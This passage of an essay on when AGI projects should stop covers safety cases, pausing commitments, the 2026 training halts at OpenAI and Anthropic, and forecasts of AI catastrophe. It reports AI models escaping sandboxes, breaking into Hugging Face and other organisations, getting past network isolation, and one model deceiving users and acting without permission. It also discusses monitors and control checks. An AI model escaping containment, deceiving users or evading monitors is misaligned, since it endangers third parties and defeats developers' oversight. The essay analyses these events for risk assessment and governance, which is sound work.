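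Their approach has two problems. They oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a good case should fit its particular system. That flexibility helps engineers who want to find the truth, but a company racing its competitors can use it to justify continuing whatever the results. They also accept the rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". With AGI, the risk owner who decides what is practicable works for the developer, while most of the people who would bear the risk do not.

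### If-then commitments

A developer also has to say what it will do if it cannot make a convincing case. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated ability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or will halt. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who helped popularise the idea in 2024, gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get such help. People who disagree about the future can still agree on the promise, because a sceptic who expects no model to reach the threshold loses little by accepting it.

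Halting rules are if-then commitments in which the developer promises to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the published policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards can't manage the risk. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether these conditions are met. *All the lab's AI safety plans* describes the arrangements in 2025: Google DeepMind relied on internal safety councils, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reported to the company's leadership and a board committee, and Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

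A halting rule had some effect at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of danger, which is how a threshold with a safety margin should work. But some training of Astra continued under stricter controls, so the rule did not stop all work on the model.

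A less encouraging example is Anthropic, whose earlier policy promised to pause training if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Under version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would delay while it held a significant lead, but it no longer promised to pause if a competitor was close behind.

The change makes some sense, since a pause by one company achieves little if a rival would soon build an equally dangerous system. An honest, limited promise may also be better than a grand one the company would abandon under pressure. But the new promise no longer applies in a close race, when developers have the strongest reasons to neglect safety. A company with a two-month lead can offer at most a two-month pause, however bad its test results are.

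In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe AI. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but the condition is a change in the company's own beliefs. Outsiders could use it only if Anthropic named the evidence that would change its mind.

### Coordinated pausing

One answer to the problem of rivals is for them all to stop together. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this called coordinated pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. The developers then analyse the problem, and each resumes when it has adequate safeguards. They could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract, or use a shared auditor whose findings bind them all. A government could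 also require it by law.

The scheme would help when no company gains enough by stopping alone but all would gain if they all stopped. However, it also discourages thorough testing, because the harder a developer looks for dangerous abilities, the more likely it is to halt the whole industry. A shared auditor would reduce this problem by testing every company in the same way.

False alarms also become more disruptive. Suppose four companies each run one major test every three months, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and each false alarm would halt all four companies. A quick second test before the others stop would prevent most of these pauses. Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In September 2026, thezvi suggested that Anthropic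 hold back its strongest new models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Because of legal concerns, he didn't ask for an official announcement or commitment.

OpenAI paused in August without Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This was a bold claim less than three weeks after Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations, and it found a fourth incident that same month. An outside auditor might have been less willing to accept that only OpenAI had a problem.

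In their statement of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman cited OpenAI's experience to argue for common rules. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, they said that OpenAI had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. They want each company to show that it has adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit, which they would base partly on perplexity. They don't explain in the statement how this would be enforced.

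### The halts of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox during a test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then restored a limited version of code execution and reviewed the other work case by case.

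OpenAI had already suspended one model that summer for a different reason. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried out a model that could work alone for long periods, and how the company withdrew access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access. This is a good example of a useful pause because the original problem determined what the company had to fix and test.

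Four larger halts followed.

| Halt | Evidence behind it | Who decided | Condition for resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks without RL on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned RL run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | OpenAI | Stronger sandboxes and monitoring; for the largest run, results from smaller ones | OpenAI said it intended to involve outsiders later |
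| OpenAI, September: 11 days without training or evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got past the network's isolation | OpenAI | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | Outside assessors signed agreements in November |
| OpenAI, September: no release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception than its predecessor and more action without permission | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | None for this version; OpenAI hopes to train the base model further | Internal tests only |
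| Anthropic, November to January: no pretraining of its next frontier model | No incident; a wish to meet a higher standard | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety | METR staff inside the company could examine it |

When OpenAI described its August pause to reporters, it said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports great cost and delays to research. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This substantial, continuing expense is better evidence of a real change than the two-week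 pause.

The September halt raises doubts about how well OpenAI had judged its progress. In August, OpenAI said it had designed new controls so that a single breach would not be enough for a model to reach the internet. About a month later, a model in training found a faulty setting and got limited internet access. Either the new controls didn't cover that route or they weren't working properly everywhere. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping a second time, but the episode shows why a developer's confidence in its own controls is a poor basis for resuming work.

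GPT-6.1 Astra is an easier case, because a model that misleads users about what it has done is also a bad product. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The company had released the previous Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a current model. The decision shows that bad alignment results can stop a release at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a deceptive model that customers loved.

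Anthropic's delay is the only one of the four that comes before pretraining begins, and that is the best time to stop a dangerous model. Mathur reports that the company is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

No incident prompted the delay, so Anthropic has no particular failure to test for before it resumes. The Associated Press reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January, but "satisfied" could mean almost anything. The number of security fixes doesn't help much either, because nobody knows how many issues remain. A better condition would be that an outside team with a fixed budget tries to steal a dummy set of weights and fails.

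Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). If a company trained such a model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of the time between models, though older models could continue the research. Two weeks may be enough for planned tests but not for slower investigations. For example, Anthropic took about seven months to discover its earliest break-in.

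### Whether anyone can verify a pause

Sceptics object that outsiders have only the company's word for any of this, and they are mostly right about the 2026 halts. A customer can see that a company hasn't released a model, but can't see which training runs are active in its data centres. Electricity use doesn't reveal much, because a developer can stop one run and use the same chips to serve customers or train something else. OpenAI's August pause was especially hard to check because it applied only to models "intended for deployment", and only the company knew which ones those were.

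It is even harder to know what would have happened without the pause. Anthropic may have been ready to start pretraining in November, or it may have been waiting for chips or a better design. According to Alberto, some people had already dismissed Amodei's September call for a slower pace as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. The November delay came after the sale, so that explanation is less convincing, but a public company still benefits from a reputation for caution.

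A listed company that misled investors about its next product could face lawsuits, and many employees would know if a supposedly halted run was still going, so there is reason not to assume that companies are lying. But those employees may be afraid to speak. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that outside assessors at OpenAI must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee who wanted to report a secret training run probably wouldn't want the company to know about the conversation.

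An inspector with good access could verify a pause fairly easily. The developer would give the inspector a list of its computing clusters and records of what each one had run. The inspector would compare these with electricity bills and talk to staff in private. Records that nobody can edit, which OpenAI already recommends for studying incidents, would make this more reliable. Such access is possible, since METR examined Anthropic's records of computing power during its study of AI research. A secret cluster could defeat the method, but a training run large enough to produce a leading model would be hard to hide from everyone.

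Verifying that it is safe to resume is much harder, because the inspector has to judge the safety case itself. thezvi reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are the right claims to examine, but for two of them Apollo can at best report that it found no bad behaviour, and its confidence will depend on how much it can search.

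An unverified pause can still reduce risk if the developer has actually stopped, so critics have no reason to discourage one. But it gives rivals little reason to stop too. A developer that wants rivals to follow should let an inspector publish which runs it has halted, when it halted them, and what test it must pass before resuming them.

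## Combining the evidence, and why confidence stays low

By this point an assessor may have a forecast of the next model's abilities, some test results, an opinion of the management and a safety case with a few gaps. These findings will often conflict, but someone still has to combine them into one probability of catastrophe, because the stopping rule compares that probability with what would be lost by stopping.

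### One probability from many findings

Bayes' theorem is the standard way to combine evidence. Suppose 5% of AGI projects are dangerous, meaning they would cause a catastrophe if they continued, and an assessor flags 80% of the dangerous projects but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, the assessor flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. A flagged project therefore has a 17% chance (40/230) of being dangerous. The assessor clears the other 770 projects, of which 10 (1.3%) are dangerous.

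A flagged project is about 13 times as likely to be dangerous as a cleared one, but the assessment may still make no difference to the decision. Suppose that stopping would remove the risk entirely and is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.5%. The risk is 17% for a flagged project and 1.3% for a cleared one, so the project should stop either way. A clearance would justify continuing only if the assessor caught more than 92% of dangerous projects without flagging more of the harmless ones. If stopping were worthwhile only when the risk was above 5%, the original assessment would be accurate enough to decide whether the project should stop.

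The calculation is easier with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Dangerous projects are four times as likely as harmless ones to get a flag, so a flag multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 19. A clearance divides them by four. An assessor with several findings can multiply the odds once for each, as in this invented example:

| Finding | Dangerous projects where it is true | Harmless projects where it is true | Effect on the odds |
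|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast puts the next model above a capability threshold | 90% | 30% | × 3 |
| Prototypes never tried to leave the sandbox | 60% | 90% | × 0.67 |
| Inspectors may publish without the company's approval | 20% | 40% | × 0.5 |
| The safety case has a serious unanswered objection | 75% | 50% | × 1.5 |

Together these multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability from 5% to about 7%, a small change for a lot of work. A real assessor would also have to guess the percentages, because nobody has a collection of dangerous AGI projects to calculate them from.

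Multiplying in this way assumes that the findings are independent. If a second assessor with the same accuracy also clears a project, its risk falls from 1.3% to 0.33%, which is below the stopping level. But if the second assessor runs much the same tests, a dangerous project that passed the first assessment might have a 60% chance of passing the second, and a harmless one a 90% chance. The risk would then fall only to 0.87%. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several assessment techniques instead of relying on one, which is good advice as long as the techniques can fail for different reasons.

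The result also depends heavily on where the assessor starts:

| Probability before the assessment | After a flag | After a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.025% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

With a stopping level of 0.5%, the first person would continue and the other two would stop, whichever result the assessment gave. Only someone whose starting estimate is between about 0.13% and 2% should let the result decide. So people can agree completely about what an assessor found and how reliable the finding is, and still disagree about whether to stop.

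### Errors in the risk analysis itself

An assessor can also make a mistake in the reasoning that produced the number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

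Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% risk of disaster if it does. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times what the developer claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. The developer could improve its calculated risk to one in a billion and the total would barely change.

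A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and papers can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model ignored reactions in one form of lithium.

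The paper's main example is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere, which is over a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not mean that the danger is real.

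Physicists have claimed much smaller probabilities than these. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

When a risk is estimated at one in a million, extra uncertainty will nearly always raise the estimate, because it has almost no room to fall. This reasoning does not forbid every action that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that keeping hold of it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Critics of an AGI project therefore still have to describe a plausible route to catastrophe.

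Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most when the argument claims a project is almost perfectly safe. The correction also lowers estimates of near-certain doom. Suppose a critic's argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is only 10%. The total risk is then 72%, which is much lower but still high enough to stop the project under any reasonable rule. For an estimate of 5%, the possibility of error usually changes the total much less.

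Independent arguments are the best remedy for low confidence. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. First, the black holes should evaporate. Second, any that didn't evaporate should be unable to lose their electric charge. Third, if such black holes could survive and do harm, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. There would be danger only if all three arguments failed. Most arguments for the safety of an AI model are less independent, because one very capable model might defeat several controls at once.

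### What forecasters disagree about

Asking many people should cancel out some individual errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the most ambitious attempt, a 2022 tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions). Over four months they made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats, argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded accuracy and reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

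The experts and superforecasters stayed far apart. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Individual estimates varied widely, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

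Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Across 38 of them, the experts and superforecasters did about equally well, but both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the scores that language models actually reached on three tests: 21%, 25% and 44% for the experts, and 9%, 7% and 20% for the superforecasters. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. It is a weaker reason to distrust their forecasts about extinction, because someone can be right that models will pass a mathematics test and wrong about what they will do afterwards.

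*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt, in April and May 2023, to find out why people disagreed about AI risk. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking on video calls. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds.

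Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Both put the chance of AI outperforming people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at around 90%, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger.

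The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters for a particular project because a danger centuries away would not require stopping next year's training run.

A reader of the institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to move people chosen for their good judgement, it probably isn't a good argument. The reader added that superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2%, while people who have devoted their careers to AI risk would lose a lot by admitting that it was tiny. This is a serious point against the worried group. However, superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, where assuming that the world changes slowly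 usually works, and that assumption may work badly for a technology with no precedent.

The newest comparable survey is the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median estimate of the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks by then. The survey closed a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so some of the experts might answer differently now.

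| When and who | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022, experts | The same | 3% |
| 2023, sceptics | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 2023, worried experts | The same | 20% |
| 2026, experts, slow progress | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| 2026, experts, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

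These rows cannot show whether opinion has shifted, because the events and the people differ. Estimates also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is very different from mass death.

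Averaging the forecasts doesn't settle the question either, because the result depends on the formula. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric average of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives 1.7%, about a sixth as much. These forecasts also cover the whole world, so estimating a single project's share of the risk still requires evidence about that project.

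### No past cases and no agreed comparison

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Nobody has built an AGI yet, so the past gives no base rate for AGI disasters. People would also find no extinction in humanity's record whatever the risk had been, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that any estimate of the risk from a technology should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct, but that doesn't follow, for these two reasons. The essay is more convincing when it says that forecasts more than about five years ahead are very hard to check.

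With no past cases to go on, people compare AI with something else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world while remaining tools that people controlled. The worried participants in the 2023 study compared it with the arrival of humans on most continents, after which many of the large mammals there died out. Someone who starts with electricity might give a new project a 0.1% chance of disaster, while someone who starts with the mammals might give it 50%. An assessment like the one above would then leave their estimates as far apart as the first and last rows of its table.

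The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the comparison with ordinary technology point by point. For example, it rejects the claims that advanced AI must spread slowly and that people could keep AI safe by controlling it without aligning it. Arguing about separate claims is more useful than arguing about whether AI is "really" like an ordinary technology or a species, which no one can measure. Observers can check some of the claims, for example by measuring how fast companies adopt AI agents.

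On their site AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection to these probabilities. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid while ignoring what people might do about it, but ignoring human action with AI leaves no risk to estimate, since people have to build the AI first. They think forecasters avoid this problem by imagining that abilities improve while safety doesn't, which is unrealistic because companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of development.

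This is a good objection to a single figure for the whole world, but it is weaker against an assessment of one project, which can include the developer's actual safety work. Product development also doesn't always favour safety, as Anthropic showed when it chose the more usable version of Mythos 5.

### Assessors with an interest in the answer

The people who know most about a project usually have a stake in the verdict. Developers want to continue, and their employees want to keep their jobs. Critics would be among the most important people alive if they were right, and they may also depend on donors who share their worries. Ord and colleagues note that wanting a particular answer can bias how people build a model, whether they are advocates hoping to find safety or protesters hoping to find danger.

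Independent evaluators also face this problem. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author of METR's study of Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR now requires anyone in this position to withdraw. At the time, none of its employees held shares in Anthropic, but METR had acknowledged that some had strong social ties to people at AI companies. The article also describes AI safety as a small world in which two of the most prominent people giving warnings are married to each other.

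The opinions of ten worried people who read the same essays and have the same funder should not count as ten independent assessments, and neither should those of ten confident employees of one company. These shared influences don't show that anyone's conclusions are wrong.

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Employees don't normally benefit from saying this about their industry. The suspicion that such warnings are marketing, meant to make the product sound powerful, doesn't fit someone like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic as he gave his warning.

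Sincere people can still be badly wrong about the size of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk within a decade did not seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

### The fire-alarm argument

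Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that people who wait for a clear warning about AGI won't get one. He starts from a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that, since people can already see the smoke, the main use of a fire alarm is to let everyone know that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

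In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that no event will give people an agreed signal that AGI is near. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. Experts who are sure that AGI is distant also struggle to name a modest task that AI will still be unable to do in two years. If no agreed signal is coming, people who wait for one before acting will act too late.

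The events of 2026 mostly support his view. AI models broke into real companies, and two leading developers halted training runs, yet informed people still drew opposite conclusions. For example, they disagreed about METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, while a sceptic wrote that the report was missing too much to support such a claim. Later in November, OpenAI published richer data about its own research, which showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Both sides can cite some of these results as support.

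The fire-alarm argument explains why people might ignore real warning signs, but it isn't evidence of how likely a disaster is. It can also make belief in the danger impossible to disprove. If a break-in is evidence of danger, then a year in which people looked hard for break-ins and found none must be evidence of safety. A critic who raises their estimate of the risk after bad news but doesn't lower it after good news is misjudging the probability.

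People can also set a capability threshold with an early warning level. The warning works only if developers and critics agree beforehand what score would trigger it, and if a trusted outsider reads the result.

### Evidence that should move both sides

Evidence is worth collecting only if it could change someone's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the data page for the 2023 study, gives the example of a forecaster, Eve, who puts the risk of doom at 3% and would keep it there whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured a hundred people by 2030. News about cyberattacks therefore has no value to her in estimating this risk.

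Participants in the study looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the sceptics and the worried group closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said they would respond to a real demonstration, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years of progress went by without one. Even so, the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups. Near-term economic effects and many general advances in ability, which take up much of the public debate, mattered less to both groups.

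The 2026 break-ins are partial evidence on this question. Models escaped from test environments without permission, but OpenAI could still stop them once it knew. If a model kept copies of itself running despite a serious effort to remove them, that should alarm any sceptic. Reassuring evidence should be just as specific. For example, a developer might use its alignment research to predict how its next model would misbehave, publish the prediction, and be right about several models in a row. That would be much better evidence that the developer understood its models than another set of clean test results, which can't rule out rare failures. Publishing the evidence behind METR's speed-up estimate would also help, whichever side it favoured.

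People can agree on a decision without agreeing on the probability. Suppose a sceptic gives a project a 0.12% chance of causing a catastrophe, a worried expert gives it 20%, and both would stop above 0.5%. They then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the project is dangerous as if it is harmless. The sceptic's estimate rises to 1.2% and the expert's to 71%. Their estimates are now further apart in percentage points, but both want to stop. Persuading the expert to continue would now take evidence about 500 times as likely if the project is harmless as if it is dangerous. Before arguing further, each could usefully say what evidence would be that strong.

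### How to state the judgement

A claim that a project is "extremely dangerous" is hard to use or check. To make the judgement useful, an assessor should specify the project step being judged, the harm, the period and the alternative, because the decision depends on how much stopping would lower the risk. The assessor should also give a range. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 1%, but the stopping rule should use the average, 3.7%, because that gives the correct expected loss. Wide uncertainty therefore doesn't justify acting as if the risk were at the low end of the range.

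The assessor might write: "If this training run starts in March, we put the chance that it leads to a catastrophe by the end of 2028 at about 4%, though it could plausibly be as low as 0.1% or as high as 10%. Delaying the run by three months so that an outside team can attack the sandbox would probably reduce the chance to about 2%. Our estimate rests mostly on tests that the model may have recognised as tests. We would at least halve the estimate if records of real use showed the same good behaviour as the tests did, and we would ask for a longer halt if the outside team breached the sandbox."

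A developer can dispute any part of that statement, and a second assessor can repeat the work. The assessor should disclose who paid for the assessment, what the company removed from it, and how the estimate would change with a different starting probability. An assessor who can't defend even a rough range should say so and explain which decision would be right at a low and a high probability. If stopping for three months is worthwhile at both 0.1% and 10%, the decision to stop doesn't depend on the exact figure.

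## What critics outside a project can do

A critic outside a project who judges it dangerous enough to stop has no authority to stop it. They can still try to influence people who do, through means ranging from a private letter to an international treaty. The stronger measures affect more people and usually need more of them to agree.

### Private argument and published criticism

A private letter works only if the developer is willing to reply and the argument is specific enough to answer. Goertzel answered his critics, but they took years to write their argument down. Private argument probably works best for people close to a project. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in response to its own researchers, who had seen the test results.

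Developers can also try to talk critics out of their risk estimates in private, which is harder when the critics have published their reasoning. The astronomer Martin Rees had put the risk of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider at no more than one in 50 million. John Ellis, a theorist at CERN, which runs the collider, contacted Rees and got a statement from him that he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk. Ellis kept the statement in case the question came up again, according to the legal scholar Eric Johnson in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*.

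Published criticism of the Large Hadron Collider improved CERN's safety argument. In 1999, physicists said that no collider would be able to make a black hole in the foreseeable future. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the new collider might make them under certain assumptions. CERN commissioned a report, which concluded in 2003 that any black holes would quickly evaporate. A year later, a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation cast doubt on whether it happens, so CERN commissioned more work, which drew on observations of stars.

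None of this affected the decision to run the collider. Ellis said in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and that their result was a "foregone conclusion". Critics of AI developers have a further difficulty because AI companies keep much of their safety analysis secret, whereas CERN published its own.

### Refusing money or labour

Refusing to fund a project can hold it back if it needs the money. Goertzel lacked the $25 million he wanted in 2010, and a few unwilling donors could make a difference to a project of that size. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, according to Freedom Bunker, so one investor's refusal would hardly affect it.

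Skilled researchers are harder to replace than money. Anyone who refuses a job over safety can tell the company which specific change would have made them accept. Amodei asks new recruits to do something similar by telling the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. In an essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei claims that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to get the job.

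Refusal is more powerful when many employees refuse together. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire, but the military found other contractors. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. The staff had more power than the directors, but they used it to overrule the board, which was supposed to be able to stop the company.

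### Resignation and protected disclosure

Resigning in protest makes a warning more credible, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got a lot of attention. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* notes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk backed an industry-wide slowdown after an Anthropic employee warned of a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. The order of events doesn't prove that the warning persuaded them. When a safety researcher resigns, the project also has one fewer person working on safety.

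Some companies have tried to keep former employees quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose his shares. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. This made later warnings easier, but it didn't stop work on any model.

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not legally punish an employee for making. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It mainly covers staff whose job is to manage such risks, and it gives no general permission to hand documents to journalists. An employee should therefore talk to a lawyer before making a disclosure, and should report the evidence itself, not just an opinion that the company is reckless.

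### Open letters and protest

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer agreed to the pause, and the letter offered no way for a company to commit to pausing only if others did. But it led newspapers and politicians to seriously discuss stopping AI development.

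*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports that tens of thousands of people backed the 2025 superintelligence statement, which instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once most scientists agreed that the work would be safe and under control, and the public strongly backed it. The statement set no end date and did not say who would decide whether scientists agreed, and no government adopted it.

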